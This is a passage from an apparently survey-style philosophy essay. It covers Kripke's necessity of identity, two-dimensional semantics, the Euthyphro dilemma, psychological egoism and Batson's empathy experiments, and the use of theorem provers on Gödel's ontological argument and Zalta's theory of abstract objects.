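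*What Kripke Should have Said* (Stanley 2008) discusses a challenge to Kripke's verdict on the Gödel case. Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich argued that speakers in Hong Kong think "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt. If they are right, Kripke's verdict is less widely shared than he assumed. But the case was one of his many arguments about how names refer, and the necessity of identity does not depend on it, since a name can be rigid even if a description determines whom it refers to.

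### The necessity of identity

In 1947 the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proved that if *x* and *y* are the same thing, they are necessarily the same thing. Kripke's *Identity and Necessity*, a paper of 1971, noted that philosophers still usually took it for granted that an identity could be contingent. If □ means "necessarily", the proof is:

1. Everything is necessarily identical to itself: ∀*x* □(*x* = *x*).
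2. If *x* = *y*, whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*. (This is *Leibniz's law*.)
3. Suppose that *x* = *y*.
4. By line 1, it is true of *x* that *x* is necessarily identical to it.
5. So by line 2, it is true of *y* that *x* is necessarily identical to it: □(*x* = *y*).

Therefore ∀*x*∀*y*(*x* = *y* → □(*x* = *y*)). The proof leaves aside situations in which the thing does not exist. Kripke also asked which pair of things could be a counterexample. Two different things can't be a counterexample, because they are not identical, and neither can a thing and itself.

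The proof that identities are necessary is about things, not sentences, so the contingent sentence "The number of planets is eight" is not a counterexample. The sentence is contingent because "the number of planets" would pick out a different number if there were nine planets. But the number it actually picks out is eight, and that number could not have been any other number. To apply the proof to sentences, we need rigid expressions.

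The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. If both names are rigid, each picks out Venus in every possible situation in which Venus exists, so there is no situation in which Hesperus exists and is not Phosphorus. But people needed astronomy to find out that they are the same. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" therefore seems to be both necessary and a posteriori.

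Most people feel that Hesperus could have turned out not to be Phosphorus. Kripke explained this feeling by describing a possible situation in which people saw the same lights in the sky and used the same two names, but the lights came from two different planets. "Hesperus" would then have named something other than Venus, though Venus would still have been Venus.

The proof looks hard to resist, but it leads to the surprising conclusion that a clay statue and the lump it is made from are two things in the same place. The lump could survive being squashed and the statue could not, so by Leibniz's law they are not identical. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 41.8% of respondents accepted that they are two things, and 30.1% thought that they are one. Someone who thinks that they are one can say that whether a thing could survive being squashed depends on whether we describe it as a statue or as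 a lump.

On David Lewis's theory, "Humphrey might have won the election" means that someone sufficiently like Humphrey wins in some other world. Since different descriptions can call for different kinds of likeness, Leibniz's law need not hold for what might have happened to a thing. Kripke objected that Humphrey would probably not care whether someone else, however similar, had won in another world. Critics can use Lewis's theory to challenge the use of Leibniz's law in the proof that identities are necessary, but they must then accept an unusual account of what "might have" means.

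Other philosophers accept the proof but doubt that the identity is a posteriori. Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames hold that a name contributes to a sentence only the thing it names. On their view, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses the same proposition as "Hesperus is Hesperus", which we know a priori, without astronomical observation.

One could reply that only the sentence is a posteriori, not the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this reply may make every sentence a posteriori, even "The circle cannot be squared", since we need experience to learn what any sentence means. But the two cases still seem to differ, whatever we decide about propositions. People who already understand the sentence about the circle need only a proof to see that it is true, while people who understand both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" may still need to observe the sky to learn that the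 names refer to the same thing.

### Water and origins

Kripke thought that his basic examples of necessary truths known by experience follow a general pattern:

1. If P, then necessarily P. (We know this a priori.)
2. P. (We learn this from experience.)
3. So necessarily P.

Kant said that experience can teach us that something is so, but not that it could not be otherwise. Kripke agreed that experience alone can't teach us that something could not be otherwise, but he thought Kant was wrong to conclude that we don't need experience at all to know it.

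For Hesperus and Phosphorus, the first line follows from the proof and the rigidity of the names. For water, we need a different reason to accept it. *Kripke on Modality* suggests a principle, which Kripke did not state himself, that if a substance has a definite composition, nothing with a different composition would be that substance. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so by this principle a liquid made of something else would not be water, however much it looked and tasted like it.

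A similar principle concerns origins. Queen Elizabeth II was the daughter of George VI. If a tabloid reported that her father was really Harry Truman, we would need evidence such as a DNA test to refute it. But Kripke thought that no daughter of Truman could have been Elizabeth. If we imagine history going differently from some time before her conception, it seems that only someone who came from the same egg and sperm would be her. Kripke similarly thought that a particular wooden table could not have been made from ice instead.

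These conclusions are less secure than the claim that everything is identical to itself. Someone who believes in souls might say that Elizabeth's soul could have had a different body and different parents. Kripke allowed that his conclusion might be open to challenge if we had a clear idea of the soul as an independent thing, but he denied that we do.

### The standard meter

Kripke also thought there are probably contingent truths that we can know a priori. Suppose someone introduces the word "meter" by pointing to a stick in Paris and declaring that one meter is the stick's length at that moment. This person doesn't have to measure the stick to know that it is one meter long. But if someone had heated the stick, it would have been longer than a meter. "One meter" rigidly designates a certain length, and the stick only helps to fix which length that is.

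Many philosophers dispute this example because they find it hard to believe that we can learn a fact about a stick just by introducing a word. "I am here" is easier to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) explains that anyone who says this sentence says something true. Still, the speaker could have been at the beach instead.

### Essence and convention

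An *essential* property is one that a thing could not have lacked. In 1981 Salmon argued that claims about essence do not follow from the theory of reference. Even if "water" is rigid, meaning that it picks out the same substance in every possible situation, we still need to know what makes something the same substance. Someone who thought this depends on how a liquid looks, tastes and behaves could accept that "water" is rigid and still hold that water might have had a different composition. To rule this out, we need the principle that being the same substance requires having the same composition, which is a claim about substances, not words.

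This seems right, and Kripke had not really claimed otherwise. Salmon had already criticized one of his footnotes in a 1979 article, and Kripke replied in the preface to the 1980 edition of his lectures that the footnote was not meant as a rigorous proof of essentialism from the theory of reference alone. These examples therefore depend mostly on the principles about composition and origins, and the main support for those principles is what we are inclined to say about imagined cases. Such cases can still be persuasive. Gutting thinks Kripke gave good reasons to take his picture of necessity seriously and develop it, a method Gutting calls "persuasive elaboration".

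Alan Sidelle accepts many of Kripke's examples but thinks the necessity in them comes from our conventions. On this view, we have in effect adopted a rule that nothing counts as water, in any possible situation, unless it has the same composition as the stuff in our lakes. Chemists then tell us what that composition is. Similarly, a city might decide that its bus fare must always equal this year's. We would have to look up this year's fare to know what next year's must be, but the rule would keep the fare from changing.

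One could object that a rule about the word "water" can't explain why water could not have had a different composition. If we had adopted another rule, we would have used the word for other things as well, but the liquid in the lakes would have been the same. Sidelle could reply that this assumes what he denies, that regardless of how we classify things, the liquid has a nature that determines what it could have been.

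Kripke's examples count against the positivists' claim that every necessary truth is analytic, because no rule of language implies that the lakes contain H₂O. But they don't refute Sidelle's view. *Kripke on Modality* suggests that the principles about composition and ancestry are analytic. If so, Sidelle can argue that the necessity comes from language and the rest from experience. In the comments on *Examples of Solved Philosophy*, a reader cited Sidelle as a critic of Kripke's claim that some necessary truths are a posteriori. Chappell replied that even conventionalists like Sidelle grant the claim and dispute only its significance.

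### Two-dimensional semantics

We can easily construct necessary truths that we know only from experience if we use "actually" as logicians do, to refer to our own world even when describing another. Obama won the 2008 American election, so "Obama actually won the 2008 election" is true of every possible situation, including those in which he lost, because it is always about what happened in our world. We know the sentence is true only from experience, but we learn nothing about Obama's essence from it, since he could easily have lost.

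Frank Jackson and David Chalmers think that something similar is true of "Water is H₂O". On Jackson's version, "water" means roughly "the actual stuff that is clear and drinkable, falls as rain and fills the lakes around here". Consider a world in which that stuff is H₂O, and another in which it is a liquid with a different composition, which Hilary Putnam called XYZ. We can ask what would be true if a world turned out to be our own. We can also take it as settled which world is ours, and ask what would be true if things had been different. *Two-dimensional semantics* keeps track of both questions. For "Water is H₂O", the answers are:

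| | Said of the H₂O world | Said of the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
| If our own world is the H₂O world | True | True |
| If our own world is the XYZ world | False | False |

If our lakes contain H₂O, "water" refers to H₂O even when we describe the other world. "Water is H₂O" is therefore true of both worlds, which is why it is necessary. If our lakes had turned out to contain XYZ, "water" would have referred to XYZ, and the sentence would have been false of both.

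To find out whether the sentence is a priori, we read the table diagonally, from top left to bottom right, treating each world as if it were our own. The sentence is true in one case and false in the other. We can't tell which case we are in without doing chemistry, so it is a posteriori.

Suppose that a proposition is just a division of possible worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false. The top row is a proposition that is true in both worlds, so we need no experiment to rule out a world where it is false. The diagonal is another proposition, roughly that the stuff in the lakes is H₂O. We need experience to know this one, but it could have been false. Chalmers and Jackson conclude that the sentence is associated with two propositions, neither of which is both necessary and knowable only by experience. If they are right, the older view was wrong about sentences but may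 still be right about propositions.

Soames objects that this brings back the descriptions that Kripke had refuted. Ordinary speakers can't state a condition that picks out water in every world, just as many can't say what distinguishes Gödel from Schmidt. Jackson replies that they don't have to state it, because when they judge that "Gödel" would not refer to Schmidt, they show what condition they are using, even if it is a complicated one about how the name reached them. This answers the particular counterexamples but assumes that each speaker has such a condition in mind. Critics think people may instead rely on others in their community to determine what a word refers to.

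Another of Soames's objections concerns sentences that combine necessity and belief, such as "Necessarily, if Hesperus is a planet and Mary believes that Hesperus is a planet, then Mary believes something true." This sentence is obviously true. But if "necessarily" concerns the top row and "believes" concerns the diagonal, then Mary believes that the brightest object in the evening sky is a planet. In a situation where a comet outshines Venus every evening, she could believe this and be wrong, although Venus would still be a planet. The sentence would then be false.

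Chalmers replies that what people believe has both dimensions. In the imagined situation, Mary's belief is about the comet, so she does not believe that Hesperus is a planet, and the sentence is correct after all. This reply seems to work, but it weakens the original conclusion. If a single proposition can have two dimensions, it can be necessary because of one and knowable only by experience because of the other.

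The dispute matters partly because of the philosophy of mind. Some materialists hold that pain is a process in the brain, and that this is a necessary truth we learn from experience, like the truth that water is H2O. Kripke replied that we can't explain away the apparent contingency of the link between pain and the brain process as we can with water, because something could look and feel like water without being water, but nothing could feel like pain without being pain. Chalmers argues more generally that whatever ideal a priori reasoning can't rule out describes a genuine possibility, and he uses this to argue that consciousness is not physical.

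Many philosophers reject that step. The 2020 survey asked about "zombies", imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no consciousness. The most popular answer, at 36.5%, was that zombies are conceivable but not possible, while 24.4% thought they are possible.

### Agreement about names and necessity

In the same survey, 46.3% favored a causal theory of reference, like the one Kripke sketched, and 22.1% favored its traditional rival, a descriptive theory. On proper names, 38.7% were Millians, who hold that a name means only the thing it names, and 36.1% were Fregeans, who think it also has a sense. No view had a majority on either question. These disagreements don't undermine the necessity of identity, since a Fregean can also hold that names are rigid.

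The survey did not ask whether any necessary truths are knowable only by experience. But Chalmers, Jackson and Sidelle accept that some sentences are both necessary and a posteriori, although each rejects part of Kripke's interpretation of this. Soames also accepts such sentences, and he thinks that some propositions are both necessary and a posteriori too. He would not count "Hesperus is Phosphorus" among these propositions, but he would count the claim that Junius, a pseudonymous eighteenth-century political writer, was not Edmund Burke, if that is true.

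The distinction between what could not have been false and what we can know a priori is about as settled as anything in philosophy. Anyone who equated the two would have to explain away even "Obama actually won the 2008 election", which is necessarily true but known only through experience. Philosophers still disagree about whether the more interesting examples reveal a necessity in the world itself. The proof that identities are necessary doesn't settle this for water or for Elizabeth's parents, because those examples also depend on principles about essence, which a conventionalist can accept as rules for using words.

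## Candidates in ethics: the Euthyphro dilemma and psychological egoism

Ethicists agree on many practical questions, such as capital punishment, but not on which general theory of ethics is right. Most of the results they offer as settled are refutations of views that people find natural before they study ethics, rather than answers to either kind of question. Examples of such views are that acts are right because God commands them and that everyone is selfish deep down.

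### The question in Plato's *Euthyphro*

In Plato's dialogue, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for letting a laborer die, and is sure that doing so is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is. Euthyphro eventually answers that the pious is what all the gods love, and Socrates asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

Euthyphro defines the pious as what the gods love, but he also says that the gods love pious acts because they are pious. Socrates replies that this doesn't fit the definition. Something is "god-loved" only because the gods love it, just as something is "carried" only because someone carries it. So if the gods love an act because it is pious, its piety can't simply be the fact that they love it. Euthyphro could have avoided this objection by answering instead that acts are pious because the gods love them.

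The modern version of the argument is meant to rule out that answer too. It is directed at *divine command theory*, on which acts are right or wrong because God commands or forbids them:

1. Either God has reasons for commanding some acts and forbidding others, or God has none.
2. If God has none, the commands are arbitrary, and God could just as well have commanded cruelty. Nothing so arbitrary could make an act right.
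3. If God has reasons, such as the suffering that cruelty causes, then those reasons make cruelty wrong, and the command adds nothing.
4. So God's commands do not make acts right or wrong.

Critics add that the theory makes "God is good" an empty claim. If being good is just meeting the standards that God sets, then "God is good" means only that God meets God's own standards, and a tyrant could also meet standards he set for himself.

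### Adams, Alston and the return of the dilemma

In 1973 the philosopher Robert Adams proposed that "wrong", as Jews and Christians use it, means "contrary to the commands of a *loving* God". A loving God would not command cruelty for its own sake. But on this proposal, believers and atheists mean different things by "wrong", so they can't really disagree about whether an act is wrong. In 1979 Adams therefore borrowed Kripke's idea about water and suggested that being wrong might be the same property as being contrary to a loving God's commands, even though the word "wrong" does not mean that. Atheists could then talk about wrongness, just as people talked about water before they knew any chemistry.

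Adams also limited his theory to obligation. He explained goodness as a kind of likeness to God, which does not depend on what God commands. This lets him reject line 3 of the argument. A parliament may have good reasons to make drivers wear seat belts, but drivers have no legal obligation to wear them until it passes a law. Similarly, God may have good reasons to forbid cruelty, even though cruelty violates no obligation until God forbids it. Adams can also say that God is good because God is loving and just, not because God obeys commands.

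William Alston took a similar view and compared God's nature to the standard meter. A table is a meter long because it matches the stick in Paris, and on Alston's view a person is good because they resemble God. Alston answers the question of what makes God good by saying that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that stopping at an individual is no worse than stopping at a general principle. The theologian William Lane Craig gives much the same answer in Reasonable Faith's *The Euthyphro Dilemma Once Again*. He holds that God is the paradigm of goodness, so God's commands are neither arbitrary nor based on anything independent of God.

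But we can ask whether God is good because God is loving, or whether being loving is good because God is. If God is good because God is loving, love seems to be the standard. If love is good only because God has it, we can't explain what is good about God by mentioning love. In *Can God's Goodness Save the Divine Command Theory from Euthyphro?*, Koons (2012) raises this kind of objection against Adams and Alston, arguing that they leave God's goodness unintelligible. Alston's comparison of God to a standard measuring stick doesn't help him, since any other stick would have done just as well as a standard of length. He can reply that God could not have had a different nature. That rules out a cruel God, but it doesn't explain what is good about the nature God has.

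The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) raises a different problem, which seems more serious for Adams. If cruelty is bad enough to give God a decisive reason to forbid it, we seem to have a decisive reason to avoid it whether or not God has spoken. It is then unclear what God's command adds. Adams answers that an obligation is more than a strong reason, because it involves someone who can make demands on us and hold us to account. This is plausible, but other people can do that too, so a defender of Adams needs to explain why only God's demands create moral obligations.

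The dilemma defeats the crude view that all value comes from God's commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody holds that God's will accounts for every kind of value, and the best-known recent defenders of command theory apply it only to obligation. A few philosophers still defend broader versions. But the dilemma doesn't show that morality is independent of God. Adams and Alston make goodness depend on God's nature, and a follower of Aquinas may hold that our duties depend on human nature, which God created. An atheist can even accept a command theory and conclude that nobody has any moral obligations. Refuting these views requires an account of obligation that works without God, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a good one.

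### Butler's argument about pleasure

If Pam risks her life to save Jim from a burning building, *psychological egoism* implies that her ultimate motive is some benefit to herself, whether or not she realizes it. May (2011) introduces the view with this example in *Psychological Egoism*. The view is about how people are, not how they should be. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) quotes La Rochefoucauld's version: "The most disinterested love is, after all, but a kind of bargain."

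A desire is *ultimate* if we want something for its own sake, and *instrumental* if it depends on a desire for something else. For example, someone who wants an espresso may have an instrumental desire to walk to Main Street because the espresso bar is there. Egoists accept that people often want to help others, but think that such desires are always instrumental. *Hedonists* are egoists who hold that each of us ultimately wants only our own pleasure and freedom from pain.

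The usual argument for egoism goes like this:

1. When people act voluntarily, they do what they most want to do.
2. People get satisfaction from doing what they want.
3. So people always act in order to get satisfaction for themselves.

In 1726 the English clergyman Joseph Butler pointed out that the satisfaction we get from fulfilling a desire presupposes the desire. A football fan enjoys a victory because the fan wanted the team to win, while someone who doesn't care who wins gets no such pleasure. So if people enjoy helping others, that does not show that they help for the sake of the enjoyment. They may enjoy it because they wanted the others to be better off.

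Joel Feinberg developed this argument in an essay he first wrote for students in 1958. He used a story in which Abraham Lincoln, while arguing that all good deeds are selfish, stopped his coach to save some piglets from drowning. When a companion asked how that was selfish, Lincoln answered that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg replied that Lincoln could not have lost his peace of mind over the piglets unless he already cared about something besides his peace of mind. Feinberg also observed that the first premise of the egoist's argument proves nothing, because the fact that all my desires are mine doesn't imply that they are all about me.

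This shows that the usual argument is invalid, but it doesn't show that egoism is false. Some pleasures, such as that of a pleasant smell, don't require an earlier desire. An egoist can also give up hedonism and say that we ultimately want our own wealth or safety. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who otherwise oppose egoism, added in 1998 that even if a pleasure comes from satisfying a desire for something other than pleasure, we may have that desire only because we want pleasure.

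Butler also argued from revenge. Vengeful people want someone else to suffer, sometimes at great cost to themselves. If they want this for its own sake, egoism is false, even if people are never kind. An egoist has to say that they really want the pleasure of revenge, which brings back the question of why they would enjoy it.

Egoists sometimes say that we care about others only because we learned as children that doing so brings rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a soldier who wants to save others. The soldier might never have had this desire if helping people had not once brought rewards, but it is still a desire to save others. To support egoism, one would have to show that such desires soon fade when they stop bringing rewards, and nobody has shown this so far.

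### Batson's experiments

The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to test egoism in the laboratory. His *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that when we feel sympathy or compassion for someone in need, we come to want that person's welfare for its own sake. Showing that people who feel empathy help more often wouldn't establish this, since they might help only to end their own discomfort at watching someone suffer. So Batson gave people an easier way to end that discomfort than helping.

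Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981), in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, had 44 female students watch what they thought was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. It was a recording of someone working with the experimenters. Elaine seemed to find the shocks very unpleasant, and the experimenters asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students could leave at once if they refused; the others would have to watch eight more rounds. To raise or lower empathy, the experimenters gave each student a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look very like her own or very different.

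If empathy makes people help only to relieve their own distress, students who could easily leave should have done so. But leaving would not satisfy students whose empathy made them want Elaine to stop suffering. According to Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* (2023), among students who could easily leave, 18% of those with low empathy agreed to take Elaine's place, compared with 91% of those with high empathy. Each group had about eleven students, so these percentages represent two people and ten people. When escape was difficult, more than half of the students with low empathy helped, presumably because helping was the easiest way to avoid an unpleasant sight.

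These groups were tiny, but further experiments by Batson and his colleagues produced the same pattern, with one exception. When the experimenters said that the shocks would be clearly painful, even people who reported a lot of empathy tended to take the easy escape. This is compatible with Batson's hypothesis, since people can want to help and want even more to avoid pain, but it suggests that the altruistic desire was not very strong.

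Batson and others also tested several rival explanations:

- *People expect to go on feeling bad after they leave.* In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues varied how easily participants thought they would be able to put the person in need out of their minds. Empathy still went with helping when they expected this to be easy.
- *People fear that others will think badly of them.* In a 1986 experiment, students read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet and could offer to spend time with her. Some believed, thanks to sealed envelopes and anonymous forms, that nobody would know if they refused. Students whom the experimenters had told to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time whether or not anyone would find out.
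- *People want to share in the other person's relief.* *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) describes three experiments on this idea. In one of them, only some participants expected to hear whether the person they helped had improved. The results again favored Batson's hypothesis.

In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that we help people when we feel at one with them. They asked participants to choose which of several pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best represented their relationship with the person in need, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them. In three studies, this sense of oneness, rather than empathy, seemed to explain helping. If I help you because I see you as part of myself, my motive may be selfish after all.

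The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* answers this well. When Sophia saves money at 30 for her life at 70, she is looking after herself, because the 70-year-old will be Sophia. But people who choose overlapping circles do not believe they are literally the other person, so their desire to help is still about someone else. Batson and colleagues also criticized the methods of the 1997 studies, and in two new experiments they found that empathy did play a role. A larger online study in 2018, with 680 participants, confirmed that empathy is associated with helping, though this alone doesn't show that the motive is altruistic.

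Some egoistic explanations remain. Even with sealed envelopes, religious participants might have helped because they feared punishment by an all-knowing God. Researchers could check this by comparing believers with atheists. Others may have helped out of habit, or to follow a moral principle or social rule for its own sake. These last explanations would refute egoism without showing that anyone is altruistic, so it is easier to show that egoism is false than that altruism exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges Batson's case for altruism impressive but not conclusive.

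### The argument from evolution

In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson distinguished psychological altruism from the altruism biologists study. Biologists call behavior altruistic if it reduces an organism's own fitness (roughly, how many descendants it will have) and increases another's, so even an organism without a mind can be altruistic in this sense. A parent who wants a child to do well for the child's own sake is a psychological altruist, even though helping the child usually increases the parent's fitness. People sometimes confuse the two kinds of altruism and conclude that evolution rules out altruism because natural selection rewards selfishness.

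Sober and Wilson then argued against hedonism by comparing two ways natural selection could have led parents to look after their children. A hedonistic parent must notice that the child is in danger, feel bad about it, and believe that helping is the best way to feel better. An altruistic parent only has to notice the danger and want the child to be safe. The altruistic design has fewer steps that can go wrong, so it should be more reliable. Since it would also have been no harder to evolve, they concluded that natural selection probably gave us some ultimate desires for the welfare of others.

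In 2007 Stephen Stich replied to Sober and Wilson that a hedonistic parent could be just as reliable as an altruistic one if the belief that helping brings relief were innate and hard to change. We avoid injury largely because of pain, so natural selection does sometimes use indirect methods. In 2011 Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson against Stich. Sober and Wilson's argument makes psychological altruism more plausible, but it depends on guesses about which kinds of motivation our ancestors could have evolved.

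Most philosophers reject egoism, but Chappell overstated the case against it when he compared its few defenders to creationists in the comments on *Examples of Solved Philosophy*. Biologists have many independent kinds of evidence for evolution, while the case against egoism rests mainly on everyday examples and on experiments that leave a few egoistic explanations open. The usual argument for egoism has been refuted as thoroughly as any argument in philosophy. Nobody has a decisive argument against egoism itself, but it is very probably false, because its defenders have to find a hidden selfish motive behind every act of kindness, duty or spite.

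### Tolerance, moral language and the repugnant conclusion

Three other candidates have the same limitation. Philosophers can refute a bad inference or a simple version of a view using logic and distinctions that all sides accept. But to choose between the main theories of ethics, they need premises about what matters, and supporters of the theories disagree about those premises.

*Moral relativists* hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture. Some people infer this from the value of tolerance. They reason that if we should not impose our morality on other cultures, no culture's morality can be better than another's. But "Everyone should be tolerant" is a moral claim about all cultures. If relativism is true, that claim holds only for cultures that accept it, and a conquering empire may do nothing wrong by its own standards. Bernard Williams made a similar objection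 in 1972. Chappell adds that valuing tolerance should lead people away from relativism. This slightly overstates the point, since a relativist in a tolerant culture can value tolerance too. The inference from tolerance fails, but relativists may have other arguments, such as one from the extent of moral disagreement.

*Expressivists* hold that moral sentences express attitudes and do not describe facts. On a simple version, which resembles Ayer's view, "Stealing is wrong" just expresses disapproval of stealing. In the 1960s Peter Geach and John Searle independently raised an objection. Philosophers call it the *Frege–Geach problem*, because Geach drew on Frege's distinction between the content of a sentence and the act of asserting it. Suppose someone argues that murder is wrong because stealing is wrong, and if stealing is wrong, then murder is wrong. When they say "if stealing is wrong",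 they are not expressing disapproval of stealing. If "wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, its meaning seems to change partway through the argument, which would make the argument invalid even though it is plainly valid.

Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, describes how expressivists have tried to answer. Simon Blackburn suggested that the "if" sentence expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of stealing while not disapproving of murder. Mark van Roojen replied that "It is wrong to disapprove of stealing and not disapprove of murder" would then express the same attitude. But that sentence and "Stealing is wrong" do not together imply that murder is wrong. The word "not" is also a problem. We can put it in three places in "Jon thinks that stealing is wrong":

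- Jon does *not* think that stealing is wrong.
- Jon thinks that stealing is *not* wrong.
- Jon thinks that *not* stealing is wrong.

"Not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that stealing is wrong" but in only two in "Jon disapproves of stealing", and we need the missing one to explain the meaning of "Stealing is not wrong". Some expressivists have responded by adding further attitudes, and others by combining attitudes with descriptions. Charlow (2013) argues in *The problem with the Frege–Geach problem* that one version of expressivism escapes the objection altogether. So the objection defeats the simplest expressivist theories and leaves defenders of better ones with a great deal to explain.

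The last candidate is an agreement about how to judge theories of population. Arrhenius's theorems show that no such theory can satisfy every attractive condition, so it matters which conditions we insist on. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They don't claim that the conclusion is true, and their reasons differ. Some think our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Others think the theorems are strong arguments for the conclusion, and others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for the conclusion to mean anything.

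In *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that nobody had surveyed the field and that thirty equally prominent people might sign the opposite statement. This is a fair objection to treating the original statement as proof of a consensus. If everyone did accept the original statement, population ethicists would have more theories to choose from.

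## Philosophical results found or checked by computer

Whether a list of conditions on a theory of population is consistent is a question of logic, and computers can answer many such questions, even if philosophers never agree on which conditions the theory should meet. A *theorem prover* searches for a proof of a statement from given axioms. A *proof checker*, such as Isabelle or Lean, verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A *model finder* searches for a situation, usually tiny, in which all the axioms are true. Finding one shows that the axioms are consistent.

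### The contradiction in Gödel's argument for God

In spring 1970 Gödel asked the logician Dana Scott to preserve some of his papers in case he died. One was a sketch of an ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from definitions and axioms alone. Scott discussed a slightly different version in a seminar, and a manuscript by Gödel later turned up among his papers. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, go through both versions step by step. Gödel left one idea undefined, that of a *positive* property. His manuscript includes these axioms and definitions:

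- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- A property is an *essence* of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has.
- A thing has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.
- Necessary existence is positive.

A *God-like* being has every positive property. Being God-like is itself positive, and no positive property is impossible, so there could be a God-like being. Such a being would have necessary existence, and being God-like would be its essence, so there would have to be a God-like being. In standard modal logic, whatever could have been necessary is true, so a God-like being exists.

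In 2013 a theorem prover called Leo-II derived a contradiction from the axioms in Gödel's manuscript on the ontological argument. According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, nobody had noticed the contradiction since the manuscript appeared in the early 1970s. The derivation uses the "empty" property of being different from oneself, which nothing can have.

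1. Since nothing can have the empty property, it is trivially true that whatever has it has any other property you like. So the empty property necessarily implies every property.
2. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
3. A thing has necessary existence only if there must be something with each of its essences. Nothing can have the empty property, so nothing can have necessary existence.
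4. So necessary existence is also impossible, and necessarily implies every property, including the empty one. Since necessary existence is positive, the empty property is positive.
5. The empty property also implies its own negation, being identical to oneself, so that is positive too. But a property and its negation can't both be positive.

Scott's definition of essence also requires the thing to have the property. Nothing then has the empty property as an essence, so the second step fails. When Benzmüller and Scott added this clause to Gödel's axioms, a model finder produced a model with one possible world and one God-like being in it.

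Leo-II found the empty property by substituting a property for a variable without any hint from the formulas that it would help. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta 2019) calls this blind guessing. Leo-II's proof was hard to read, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo spent a long time interpreting it and reconstructing it in Isabelle.

The discovery was new but small. In a 2022 mailing-list exchange titled *Odifreddi*, the mathematician Timothy Chow called the flaw a "minor, fixable bug". The philosopher Robert Adams had already noticed that an impossible property would be an essence of everything. He saw that this had unwelcome consequences but did not derive a contradiction. Gödel's earlier notes contain the missing clause, so he may have forgotten it.

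Scott's version too has a more serious problem, *modal collapse*, which means that whatever is true is necessarily true. Suppose it is raining. Then the God-like being has the property of existing while it is raining. Being God-like is its essence, so being God-like necessarily implies this property. Since a God-like being necessarily exists, it is necessarily raining. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed this out before any program confirmed it. C. Anthony Anderson changed the axioms to avoid the collapse, but his version allows for more than one God-like being. Benzmüller and Scott suspect that Gödel would have welcomed the collapse.

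Programs have also made it easier to see which assumptions each step of an argument needs. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, lists the assumptions behind every theorem in this work and confirms that Scott's conclusion requires only a fairly weak modal logic. He also turned the steps of the arguments into 294 test problems. Six provers together solved 232 of them, with a one-minute limit for each.

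None of this makes it more likely that God exists. Benzmüller and Scott show that if we state Gödel's assumptions for negative properties instead of positive ones, we can prove that there must be an "Evil-like" being, which has exactly the same properties as the God-like one. The axioms constrain the word "positive" but do not connect it with goodness. To reach a conclusion about God, we also need the premise that the properties that make a being worthy of worship obey these axioms, and a proof checker can't test that premise.

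### A paradox in Zalta's theory of objects

Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects distinguishes two ways of having a property. A living detective *exemplifies* being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes only *encodes* it, because the stories characterize him as one. For any condition on properties, the theory provides an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

Zalta knew that such a broad principle could lead to a paradox like Russell's. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let *a* be an abstract object that encodes only K. If *a* exemplifies K, then it encodes a property that it does not exemplify. That property can only be K, so *a* does not exemplify K. But if *a* does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property that it does not exemplify, and so it exemplifies K. Zalta had therefore banned expressions like the one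 that defines K.

While encoding the theory in Isabelle, Daniel Kirchner found a gap in the ban. One could hide the forbidden condition inside a definite description, and the paradox came back unless the rules for forming expressions were written extremely carefully. Zalta's theory already used a free logic, which allows descriptions that refer to nothing. Kirchner and his colleagues extended this logic to expressions for properties, so one can now write down the definition of K, but it does not pick out any property.

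This contribution was more substantial than the one about Gödel's manuscript, because it changed a theory its author was still developing. It also took more care to set up. Isabelle's logic has no symbol for "necessarily", so Benzmüller and others represent a statement by the set of possible worlds in which it is true. For standard modal logics, logicians have proved that whatever holds in every model of this kind also follows from the axioms. Nobody has proved this for Zalta's theory, so a program might prove something that is true in the model but does not follow from the theory. Kirchner avoided this by adding a layer in which proofs can use only the theory's own axioms and rules.

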